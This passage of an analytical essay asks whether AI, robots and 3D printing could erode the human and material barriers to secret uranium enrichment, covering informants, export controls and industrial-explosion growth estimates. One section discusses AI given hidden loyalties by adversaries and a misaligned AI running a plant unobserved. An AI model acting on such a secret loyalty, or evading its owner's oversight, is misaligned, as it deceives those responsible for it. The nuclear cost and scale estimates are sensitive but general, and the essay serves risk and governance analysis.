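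An informant may also have been behind the American discovery. Lewis cites a book by Ron Suskind that says American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of A.Q. Khan's supply network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify customers. Montgomery writes that American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They had penetrated the network deeply enough to follow parts from the factory to the BBC China, which they intercepted in 2003. Procurement data was useful partly because people had shown the agencies where to look.

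The evidence on Fordow and Syria is thinner, and neither case is good evidence for or against the importance of informants. ProPublica says that Israeli, American and British intelligence tracked movements in and out of the mountain at Fordow before President Obama revealed the plant in 2009, but it does not identify the first clue. It also mentions Israel's 2007 bombing of the Syrian reactor without explaining how Israel found the reactor.

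Of these sources, only Vanunu and the Iraqi engineer were clearly programme staff. The others were often suppliers, officials or outsiders who had heard something. Replacing technicians with robots would therefore cut off only some of the information. The list is also biased towards detection, because it cannot include programmes that nobody has exposed.

People also explain what a building is for, which a photograph may not show. The United States had pictures of Dimona by late 1960, and *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a report from that December that correctly said the site would include a plutonium separation plant. Later American intelligence reports treated the existence of such a plant as unsettled until the late 1960s. Satellites may get better at finding suspicious sites, but a government deciding whether to act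 will still want to know what is happening inside them.

### How the number of people changes the odds

Iraq's programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to Davis and Kay. Kemp's minimal centrifuge plant would take only about 50 people to build, and automation might reduce that to five.

Suppose that each of n people has the same yearly chance p of informing, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that at least one person informs in a given year is then:

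1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, for example, the chance that someone informs within a year is about 39% with 50 people and about 5% with five. Five people working for ten years run the same risk as 50 people working for one, so a smaller team gains little secrecy if it needs much longer to finish.

The 1% figure is invented, and Iraq's experience suggests that it is far too high for an average worker. At that rate, 27,000 people would have produced about 270 informants a year, yet much of the programme stayed hidden for a decade. Most of the workers probably knew little about the purpose of their work or had no safe way to contact a foreign government. The formula gives very different results at lower rates:

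| People | 1 in 100 inform each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 24% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

If the true rate of informing is close to 1 in 100,000, a team of 50 already faces almost no risk from informers, and cutting it to five would hardly matter. If the rate is close to 1 in 100, automation would remove one of the programme's biggest risks. The rate for a small team is probably somewhere in between, because each member knows more than the average Iraqi worker did.

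Neither of the formula's assumptions is realistic. People on the same project share a government, a workplace and often a grievance, so their decisions are not independent. When inspectors interviewed Kamel, he sent for a major who was with him in Jordan and had once hidden missile equipment on his own farm. If 50 people would either all talk or all stay silent, a 1% chance of each person talking would mean a 1% chance of exposure, not the 39% the formula gives.

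Unequal odds have the opposite effect. If 49 people would never talk and one has a 50% chance of doing so, the average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure is 50%. The risk therefore depends heavily on who is chosen. A leader who cuts a team from 50 to five will presumably keep the five most trusted people, which could reduce the risk by much more than the formula suggests.

Foreign agencies choose their targets too. Mossad officers told ProPublica that they look for Iranians with a reason to resent the government, and offer them money, foreign education or medical care for a relative. The CIA secretly spent millions of dollars on scientific conferences to lure Iranian nuclear scientists abroad, according to ProPublica's *How the CIA Staged Sham Academic Conferences to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program*. If only five people ran a plant, an agency could concentrate this effort on them, but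 it would first have to learn who they were, which might require the kind of leak that the small team was meant to prevent.

Even with such efforts, defectors are rare. The New Republic's *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?* quotes a report that a CIA programme begun in 2005 to persuade key Iranian officials to defect had produced only a "handful" of significant departures. But a few well-placed people can reveal a great deal. Hvylya's *CIA defectors enable Stuxnet, the Iran deal and the 2025 air strikes*, which summarises an article in The New Yorker, quotes the former American official Gary Samore as saying that intelligence on Iran included details at the level of facility blueprints, though he could not link any of it to a particular defector. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* is wary of the New Yorker article, suggesting that its main source, a former CIA officer,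 wanted to repair his reputation.

Governments can make informing extremely dangerous. After the June 2025 war, Iran executed Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist, for allegedly helping Israel to assassinate a colleague. Alhurra's *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that state television broadcast what it called his confession, in which he said he had sent Israel information on Fordow and Natanz. The confession is weak evidence of what he did, since the government that executed him broadcast it, but his colleagues will have noticed the punishment.

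### People can refuse as well as inform

An engineer who would never contact a foreign spy might still resign, work slowly, or tell a minister that the plan is reckless. None of this alerts anyone abroad, so it does not appear in the table of exposed programmes, but it can delay or prevent a bomb. A government that replaced its engineers with machines would remove this internal check as well as the risk of leaks.

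In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the same loss in seizures of power. They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has long been an important check. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and corporate whistleblowers make misconduct riskier. Advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people with systems loyal to one leader or a small group. It could also develop new weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

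The argument applies only partly to enrichment. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people across an army and a government, while a small centrifuge plant needs only a few dozen even without automation. Automating a secret plant therefore removes fewer people who might resist. But a plant may have to stay secret for years, while a coup becomes public when it happens, so one person who changes their mind late in the project can still ruin it.

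AI systems might also refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train them to obey the law and reject requests that would help someone seize power, and a similar rule could cover secret work on fissile material. They also note that AI systems will by default have much less context than people and be easier to deceive. Cover stories have worked on people too. An Israeli official told the American ambassador that Dimona was a textile plant, and Iraq developed centrifuges at a former Agriculture Ministry site. But a person who spends months in a building can notice that the story does not fit and discuss those doubts with a colleague or spouse. An AI system might see only the information its operator supplies.

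Replacing people also creates a risk for the person in charge. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because too few people remain to control it. Similarly, a leader who automated a plant to guard against disloyal staff would have few ways to tell whether the AI system running it was pursuing a goal of its own.

### What could replace human sources

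Even a highly automated plant would need some people, including someone to own it and give the orders. It would need suppliers unless it could make everything itself, and its machines would eventually need repair, so a plant with no regular staff might still have to admit a repair crew. These people matter because past programmes were often exposed through suppliers and other outsiders. Tinner belonged to a supply network, and the parts on the BBC China left a trail from the factory. Mossad veterans told ProPublica that operatives had collected dust and soil at Natanz in specially made shoes, probably while posing as Europeans who installed or serviced equipment.

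AI providers could become a new kind of witness. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what customers ask, look for signs of weapons work, close accounts and alert the authorities. A human engineer who gives secret advice leaves no such record with an outside company. But the provider would have to recognise the project, even though many of the questions would look like ordinary engineering, and be willing to act against a customer that might be its own government. All of the programmes in the table predate commercial AI models, so they are no guide to how often a provider would notice.

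Automated machines also produce digital records of what they made and when. The closest precedent is Iran's nuclear archive, which a team working for Mossad stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The team took some 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs, according to USIP. Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025) reports that the files revealed another warehouse, disguised as a carpet factory, where Iran had stored undeclared nuclear material and equipment since 2009. Israeli intelligence had not known about this warehouse, even from its informants.

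Still, the discovery came nine years after Iran began using the warehouse, which would be too late to stop a quick programme. Agents also had to break into the archive, and Iraq handed over its documents only because Kamel had defected. Records seem to add to what human sources can reveal more than they replace those sources. Remote hacking could change that, since an intruder might copy a plant's records without recruiting anybody, and a heavily automated plant would have more records to steal.

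A foreign intelligence agency might turn a weapons programme's AI workers into informants. Davidson and colleagues warn that a foreign adversary could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. If every worker were a copy of the same model, one successful intrusion could compromise all of them, whereas recruiting one engineer gives access only to what that engineer knows. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to insert such a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, but they expected progress in AI to make it easier.

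### If the actor owns its models and machines

Most of these substitutes are weaker against an actor that controls its own technology. A state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no provider to report it.

| Possible source | Actor rents AI and buys machines | Actor owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and trusted staff | Remain | Remain, perhaps in smaller numbers |
| Outside suppliers | Remain | Remain for anything the actor cannot make itself |
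| Repair crews | Remain | Disappear if the actor's own robots do the repairs |
| AI provider's logs | Could reveal misuse | The actor controls any logs |
| Machine records | A manufacturer, hacker or insider may obtain them | A hacker or insider may still obtain them |

Suppliers are the most durable source on this list, because an actor that owns a model still needs uranium and specialised parts, and a robot workforce needs spare parts too. This source would largely disappear only if the actor could also mine, refine and manufacture nearly everything it used. There would also still be traces that satellites and sensors can detect, whoever owned the machines.

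A state is best placed to close off the other sources. It can keep its computers away from foreign providers, punish leaks and order domestic companies to stay silent. But it could do much of this before AI, and Iran's harsh penalties did not keep Israel out. Automation adds the ability to do without the middle-ranking engineers and technicians whom foreign agencies might otherwise recruit.

A leading AI company would own its models, but it would still have employees and investors and be subject to a government. Davidson and colleagues propose that such companies share information about how they use their computing power, and adopt security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass. These proposals are meant to prevent coups, but they could also expose a large secret engineering project. They would be much less useful if a government required them only after the company had replaced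 most of its technical staff, because executives could by then have removed the people most likely to notice false records.

A misaligned AI system would have no human colleagues to betray it, but it would usually run on someone else's computers, and the owner might keep logs of its actions. If it paid or deceived people to do physical work, those people would owe it no loyalty and could go to the police if they became suspicious. In an economy that still relies on human labour, such a system could therefore have more potential informants than a small state team.

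## What 3D printing and robots have changed so far

A weapons programme can do without most of its workers only if machines can do their jobs. In 2015 some analysts expected 3D printing to take over one important job, making specialised parts. Their forecast is now eleven years old, so it can be compared with what happened.

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object in thin layers from a digital file. Inventors patented the first machines in the 1980s. The technology spread once early patents expired and the machines became better and cheaper, according to *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute.

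### The warnings and the replies

*3-D Printing the Bomb?* (Volpe and Kroenig, 2015) is the best-known warning that 3D printing could help countries build nuclear weapons. Volpe and Kroenig saw getting the parts as one of the hardest tasks in building a bomb. A country that tries to buy or make centrifuge parts runs into obstacles and tends to alert foreign governments. With a printer and the right files, they argued, it could make many of the parts quickly, cheaply and with little skill, and hide the work more easily. They thought this danger had not yet fully arrived and urged the United States to organise new controls before it did.

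Early evidence for the warning was thin. Christopher (2016), in *Use of 3D Printing to Bypass Nuclear Export Controls*, noted that the makers of some ordinary commercial printers claimed their metal was strong enough for enrichment equipment. Christopher's project set out to test whether such printers could make the parts. Manufacturers' claims are weaker evidence than tests, and the parts need other properties besides strength.

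Sceptics replied quickly. *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (Nelson, 2015) pointed out that printed metal parts still needed extensive skilled finishing, and that export controls already covered some of the raw material. Nelson thought conventional weapons were more urgent. People were already printing guns at home, and users had downloaded one set of gun files more than 100,000 times before the US government had them taken offline. In 2017 the PRIF Blog, from a German peace research institute, called it impossible to print a complete nuclear weapon or gas centrifuge. Kelley (2017) concluded that in most cases printing would give no advantage to a state or other group seeking a bomb.

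*WMD Proliferation Risks at the Nexus of 3D Printing and DIY Communities* (Shaw, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2017) examined how far printing could produce a set of export-controlled goods. Montgomery cites the study as finding no evidence that printing had raised the risk of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons spreading.

Two years later, some of the same researchers sounded more worried. *WMD Capabilities Enabled by Additive Manufacturing* (Daase, Christopher and colleagues, 2019) described printing as having "growing relevance" to weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. Shaw, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that printers combined with advances in AI could make it much easier to work on weapons in secret. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns what had happened by 2017 and the second what might happen later. But by 2019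 AI had become part of the argument, which in 2015 had been that the printer would remove the need for skill.

### How the forecasts have fared

| Expectation in 2015 | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Industry prints demanding metal parts | Correct: arms makers print engine parts, aircraft components and much else |
| Printing removes most of the skill from making parts | Mostly wrong so far: advanced work still needs experienced designers and machinists |
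| Printed parts cost a fraction as much | Partly right: printing suits prototypes and spares, but not mass production |
| States secretly print parts for nuclear programmes | No public evidence |

The first three results come mainly from Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, who interviewed 13 specialists. Some of them said printing had cut the wait for a military part from months to days, but the survey found a wide gap between what printers can make and what armed forces use. Most military printing produces parts, although some companies now print whole drones.

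Nelson's forecast has held up best. The first fully printed gun appeared in 2013. Experts dismissed it as crude, but guns printed from later designs have killed people. Armed groups in Myanmar print small arms and some drone parts, and Ukraine has printed bomb casings and drone components during its war with Russia. The US Defense Department has relaxed its requirements for printed drone parts.

Most of these products don't need to last long. An attack drone may need to fly only once, and an army that loses one in ten drones to bad parts can send more. A centrifuge has to spin for months or years, and when it fails the plant loses output until somebody replaces it. The spread of printed weapons is therefore evidence that printing can get around controls, but only weak evidence that it can supply an enrichment plant.

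Civil nuclear plants offer a closer comparison. According to the Stimson Center, engineers installed a printed pump part in a Slovenian reactor in 2017 without having the original design drawings. A country under sanctions might want to do the same with equipment it could no longer buy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed heat-resistant components for a reactor core in 2020. These examples show that printing can meet demanding nuclear requirements. But skilled organisations did the work openly, and the Stimson Center adds that it is still hard to show that printed materials are reliable.

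The lack of a known nuclear case doesn't prove the warnings wrong. A state that had printed centrifuge parts would probably keep quiet about it, and Grand-Clément and Reinertsen studied only conventional arms. Some of the warnings also cover a period that hasn't ended. Hoffman and Volpe (2018), in *Internet of Nuclear Things*, placed the challenge "over the next decade", which ends in 2028. The absence of new nuclear states since 2015 is also weak evidence, because most countries able to build a bomb have not wanted one. The record is stronger evidence against the claim that printing would need little skill, because commercial users had strong reasons to make it that easy and have not managed to.

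### From a part to a working plant

A 3D printer works from a digital design and a second set of instructions for laying down each layer. Small changes in those instructions, the raw material or the machine can alter the finished part. Somebody then has to clean and treat the part, finish its surfaces and inspect it. A German parliamentary office that Montgomery quotes found that printing was slow, struggled with large components and required manual work before and after the machine ran.

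Qualification, which means showing that a part will do its job for as long as the user needs, is harder still. Manufacturers who have made the same part in the same way for years know how strong it is and how it wears out. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that printed metal varies more, and that its defects can be hard to find. A buyer can test one sample to destruction, but the result applies to other parts only if they match the sample.

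Small defect rates add up when a machine has many parts. Suppose a machine has 50 parts that fail independently, and all of them must work. If 99% of parts are good, only about 61% of machines will work, compared with about 95% if 99.9% of parts are good. The part success rates are invented, but the example shows why a printer that usually makes good parts can still be a poor basis for a plant.

Centrifuges also have to keep running once they are assembled, and Japan's first large centrifuge programme failed at this. The one-year plant in the earlier worked example would need about 5,400 early centrifuges. If each lasted ten years on average, the plant would lose about 540 a year, or three every two days. If each lasted only two years, it would lose more than seven a day. A plant with 100 modern machines would lose ten a year at the longer lifetime. Unreliable machines therefore mean more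 work for repair crews, who are among the people a secret programme would most like to do without.

Today's printers don't suit either kind of plant especially well. A plant with thousands of simple machines needs many identical parts, and printing makes these more slowly than many ordinary methods do. A plant with a hundred excellent machines needs fewer parts, but each must meet a higher standard.

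Printing could help more during development, when engineers make a few parts, test them and change the design. Cutting each wait for a prototype from months to days could save a lot of time if those waits take up much of the programme. It would save much less if engineers spent most of their time working out why a test had failed, a task where an AI adviser might help more than a printer.

Printing also offers only limited help in keeping a weapons programme secret. Montgomery argues that a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as a building full of ordinary ones, and that orders for certain metal powders could become a warning sign. An intelligence agency could also discover a programme by intercepting its printing files. Montgomery also cites Volpe's argument that printing could help a peaceful state reassure its neighbours if the state accepted close monitoring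 or continued to depend on foreign suppliers.

### Export controls on machines and files

Governments already controlled exports of some precision machine tools when 3D printers began to attract attention. King's College London's *Export controls and 3D printing* (2013) treated those rules as a precedent. The worry was that printing could offer a way around them. *3-D-Printing Nuke Safeguards Pondered* (Tabirian and Bradley, December 2015) reported that metal printers did not trigger export controls.

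That has changed. The main international arrangement for controlling military and dual-use exports, the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, now covers certain printers, related equipment and metal powders. Individual governments have gone further:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The United States requires a licence to export listed metal-printing equipment anywhere, with an exemption for countries that have matching controls |
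| November 2025 | The European Union adds metal printers and associated materials to its control list |
| November 2026 | The European Union adds equipment for printing energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants |

Under the American rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), officials refuse licences by default for countries under arms embargoes or of particular security concern. The rule covers related software and technology as well as machines, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies*. Montgomery's remark that printers were "not (yet)" under export control is therefore out of date.

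International agreement has been harder to reach. The United States imposed its 2024 controls before the relevant multilateral group had adopted them. The EU's 2025 list also includes some controls that EU members supported but the international groups could not agree on unanimously, according to *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* by ESU, a research unit at the University of Liège. Britain planned to follow, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The 2026 addition, summarised in AEB's *Check your material master*, is more relevant to missiles and conventional munitions than to producing fissile material.

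The American rule came nine years after the 2015 warning. That is slow, but governments acted without first discovering a printed centrifuge, whereas they had tightened earlier nuclear controls after finding Iraq's programme and the Khan network. The comparison is somewhat generous to governments, because the American rule's stated grounds are national security and regional stability in general, and it was also written with computer chips, quantum technology and aerospace in mind.

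Files remain much harder to control than machines. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen write that states define transfers of technical data differently and that much of the international guidance is not binding. Someone can email a design in seconds, but the recipient still needs a suitable machine, the right material and the skill to adjust the settings, so equipment controls can be useful even after a file has leaked. AI may weaken that protection if it becomes good at adapting a design to whatever machine the recipient owns.

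Montgomery also warns that stricter controls can backfire, because a state that cannot buy a machine may learn to build its own. Selling the machine can leave the buyer dependent on the supplier for parts and support, and give outsiders a chance to monitor its use.

### AI in plants that already run

3D printing is a way to make a plant's equipment. AI can also help run the plant, even without robots. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) surveys possible uses of AI in producing nuclear material and sorts them into three groups.

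Fault detection is the most straightforward use. Software learns a machine's normal readings and warns the operator when they change, ideally before the machine breaks. Other industries already use such systems on pumps. Similar software can look for signs of a cyberattack. One such attack, the Stuxnet computer virus, sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant. Better protection would help civil operators, but it would also make cyberattacks a less dependable way to slow a weapons programme.

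Process optimisation means adjusting settings to get more or better output. He and Degtyarev list neural networks that monitor and adjust industrial centrifuges in other separation processes. They also found a published attempt from 2002 to optimise part of a uranium centrifuge, so the idea long predates the current AI boom. In the last group, automated discovery, AI would find new materials or methods of separation. They thought in 2023 that this was still at an early stage in nuclear science.

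Most of their examples come from outside the nuclear industry. They show that a technique works somewhere, but not that it has made enrichment cheaper. The Stimson Center reports that nuclear companies have increasingly adopted language models since 2023 as assistants and for prediction and data analysis. This adoption doesn't show how much the models have increased output or saved labour.

Lower running costs would matter little to a weapons programme, since the enrichment for one weapon already costs little compared with building a first plant. Fault detection could matter far more to a beginner whose machines kept breaking, because it might determine whether the plant works at all.

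But the beginner also has the least data. He and Degtyarev explain that these systems depend on good records from the machines they monitor, and recommend that states control transfers of such data. A company that has run centrifuges for decades has plenty of records, including records of failures, while a new programme has few unless it buys or steals them. This kind of AI is therefore more useful to countries that already enrich uranium, and a hedging state could benefit from it lawfully.

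General-purpose AI models may reduce that advantage, because they might diagnose a fault without having seen thousands of earlier failures in the same plant. The 2023 survey mostly describes systems trained for one task, so it is a poor guide to how well the newest models would do.

### The work that remains for people

Factories around the world have recently installed roughly half a million industrial robots a year. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has for many years run lines on which robots build other robots for weeks without staff. Unattended production therefore already works where the product rarely changes, the parts arrive as expected and engineers have designed the whole line around the robots.

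A first enrichment plant would be much less orderly. Its builders would still be changing the design, parts would vary, and some faults would be new to everyone. Robot sales are a poor measure of readiness for that kind of work, and so is the number of humanoid robots. Manufacturers design humanoids to fit into workplaces built for people, but one that moves boxes all day may be no help with a broken pump. Better measures would be how many different jobs a robot can do, how long it works before it needs help, and whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

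Even a very reliable robot workforce might need some people. If robots carried out 10,000 tasks a day and needed help with one in a thousand, somebody would have to step in ten times a day. A few technicians could handle that, perhaps remotely, so automation could greatly reduce the staff well before it replaced everyone. A secret programme might more realistically go from 50 people to five than to none.

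3D printing took about forty years to get from its first patents to its present use, and people still do much of the designing, adjusting, finishing and inspecting. That history is a reason to doubt forecasts that go straight from a successful demonstration to a cheap, dependable factory. It doesn't rule out faster change, because printing automated only one step of production, while general-purpose robots with capable AI would be meant to do the jobs that printing left to people. They could also run many more tests side by side, but they could not so easily find out in a month whether a new part will last five years. Engineers can speed up such tests by running parts harder than normal, but they then have to judge whether the parts failed for the same reasons they would in ordinary use.

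## Arguments about a fully automated industry

If robots eventually take over the jobs that 3D printing left to people, they will change manufacturing as a whole, and enrichment equipment is a tiny part of that. Several writers argue that industry could then grow far faster than it ever has. Applied to the material barrier, their reasoning leads to an argument in five steps:

1. AI does the design and engineering.
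2. Robots under AI control do the building, operation and repairs.
3. Robots and automated factories make more robots and factories.
4. Output doubles again and again, because a shortage of workers no longer limits it.
5. An industry that large can make the equipment for producing fissile material as a by-product, with little extra effort.

Economists have studied the middle step of this argument, from AI to faster growth, for some time. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate", which typically speeds up growth. The last step, from faster growth to easier enrichment, is an inference, because the growth estimates concern industry in general and don't cover enrichment.

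### Automating design

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that research effort by AI could grow 25-fold a year once AI can do a researcher's work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The 25-fold estimate combines two trends at the time of writing. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year.

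Forethought calculates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It raises this figure to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

Faster research would matter less for centrifuges, which are old technology, than for lasers or a method nobody has found yet. Forethought expects research to speed up less where experiments are slow, such as tests of how long a machine lasts.

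In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler also treats design as central, but expects the gains to come from specialised machinery. Suppose a product takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. The obstacle is designing all those devices, which Drexler expects AI to take over. He gives no growth rate. His one recent example is a Chinese company that says AI helped it cut the cost of a chess-playing robot from about $40,000 to $1,000.

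Such a chain suits products that factories make by the million. A programme to make one weapon in a year needs about 5,400 early centrifuges or a hundred good ones, so a specialised production line would soon be idle. Unless AI also made the line very cheap, a small secret programme would gain less from this kind of automation than a large civilian industry would.

### Robots that build robots

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) has the most detailed growth estimate. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. An AI system that can do every remote job can also control a robot. Mechanical arms have been strong and precise enough for decades, and operators have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s, but the arms lacked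 a cheap and competent controller. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

The growth rate comes from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. Binder's fuller account, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, uses American tables for 398 industries, adds the buildings and machinery each industry needs, and replaces all the workers with robots and computers. For an economy with only one product, the calculation would reduce to:

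g = s / k

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output left after the economy has supplied its own inputs and replaced worn-out equipment, and k is the capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. If 60 cents of every dollar were left over and k were $1, output would grow by 60% a year, compounded continuously, and double in about 14 months. Binder solves the same problem for all 398 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest.

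Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one would because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories would have no workers. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* also allows for better production methods in the automated economy, such as using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, which roughly doubles the estimate.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Growth |
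|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI matches human researchers and keeps improving | A century of technology in a decade |
| Binder, Part 1 | Current methods, full automation, no consumption | Output doubles in 9 to 14 months |
| Binder, Part 1, with consumption | As above, but people consume part of the output | Output doubles in 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Binder, Part 3 | Better choice of production methods, no consumption | Output doubles in 4 to 8 months |
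| Drexler | AI designs specialised machinery | No rate given |

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week. They expect the process to begin with AI directing human workers, before machines can copy themselves unaided.

Binder's rates apply to an economy already reorganised around making machines. Starting from the present economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. A reader of Part 1 suggested that chip factories could delay this growth because they are complicated and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but had not studied them in detail. Moorhouse (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on a discussion forum made a broader criticism, that the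 analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism seems right, because the tables describe what would follow from full automation and can't show when AI will be able to, for example, repair a pump that has failed in an unfamiliar way.

Partial automation might be enough for fast growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. An economy can do this by moving people to the remaining tasks. Partial automation is less help to a secret plant, because the people doing those tasks could reveal the secret.

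### Fissile material as a by-product

If industrial output doubled every one to two years, five doublings would take five to ten years and raise output to 32 times today's. Kemp's $20 million centrifuge plant would then take up the same share of the economy as $625,000 does now, and a $300 million programme the same share as about $9 million. Many companies and some individuals could afford either.

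The calculation assumes that enrichment equipment becomes cheaper at the same rate as everything else. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread weapons, argues that even free expertise would leave the "irreducible physical costs of enrichment", whereas biological, chemical and cyber weapons depend much more on know-how. The word "irreducible" is accurate if AI only gives advice, but too strong for the economy Binder describes. One weapon would still take the same separative work and uranium, but the machines that do the separation could become much cheaper.

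Civilian enrichment might grow as well. Binder expects that an automated economy would rely on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants if it stopped burning fossil fuels. If enrichment also grew 32-fold, the share of the world's annual enrichment capacity needed for one weapon would fall from about one part in 11,000 to one in 360,000, and inspectors would have far more plants to check.

### What automation could cut from the cost of one plant

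Costs might fall more slowly than enthusiasts expect, because a plant's owner still has to pay the costs that automation doesn't remove. If automation removes 60% of the cost of Kemp's $20 million plant, the plant still costs $8 million, a 2.5-fold fall. For a tenfold fall, to $2 million, automation would have to remove 90%. In general, the cost falls by a factor of 1 / (1 − a), where a is the share that automation removes.

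But the prices of the metal and machines that a plant buys also include the cost of labour. Miners dug the ore, machinists made the tools, and engineers did the design work. Automating the suppliers lowers the prices the plant pays, and automating the suppliers' own suppliers lowers them further.

The table below applies this to two invented cases. In both, labour and design make up 60% of the cost at every stage of the supply chain. In the middle column, purchases from other firms are the other 40%. In the right-hand column, purchases are 30%, and the remaining 10% is spent on things automation can't supply, such as land, mineral rights and licences.

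| How far automation reaches | Fall in cost, no fixed costs | Fall in cost, 10% fixed at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| The plant only | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Its suppliers too | 6.3-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Their suppliers too | 16-fold | 6-fold |
| The whole supply chain | No limit | 7-fold |

The limit therefore loosens as automation spreads, but a small fixed share at each stage is enough to restore it. The example leaves out the cost of the robots and computers, but Binder finds that this cost would hardly slow growth even if it were ten times higher. Uranium could become one of the main remaining expenses. The feed for one weapon costs about $1.4 million at today's price, compared with $2 million for a plant, although automated mining might lower that price too.

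Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The evidence includes the spending of two rocket companies, where research and development took 28 to 48% and administration 21 to 22%. Pimpale regards both as mostly intellectual work. But even if AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall only two- to threefold, to 31 to 51% of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include assembly and purchased parts, by about 70 to 80%.

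Pimpale thinks purchased parts could become much cheaper too. An instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover the cost of design and testing from very few sales. A first enrichment plant also needs specialised parts in small numbers, so a small programme might save more than one would estimate from its own wage bill. Somebody would still have to test the parts, and AI can't do all of that testing on a computer.

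### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

A cheaper plant would be most dangerous if it enabled very large numbers of people to get a bomb. In his 2019 philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons could have been made from glass and metal, secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would soon have had the same idea. Banning the ingredients would have been nearly hopeless, since they are everywhere. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for extortion or from curiosity. The world escaped this only because fissile material is hard to make, so Bostrom in effect treats the material barrier as luck.

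The paper's general hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changed how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He gives no date or growth rate and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

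Automated industry might bring something closer to "moderately easy nukes", a milder version of the thought experiment in which five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive there, so it might not count as a threat to civilisation, but a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. A group with automated machinery would still need tonnes of uranium, which governments can track far more easily than glass.

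The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to "easy nukes" and warns against relying too much on governance to prevent them. The history of enrichment gives some support to both Hanson and Bostrom. Enrichment has become much easier over eighty years, as Bostrom might fear, but every known producer of weapons material has been a state.

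### What states would gain

A fully automated industry would let states build faster and on a larger scale. About 65,000 early centrifuges could do in a month the enrichment that 5,400 do in a year. Few governments could build that many today, but an automated factory might. According to Part 1, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, and robot crews might put up industrial buildings in three to six months. A state that raced openly for a bomb could therefore leave other governments much less time to respond, even if they saw everything it did.

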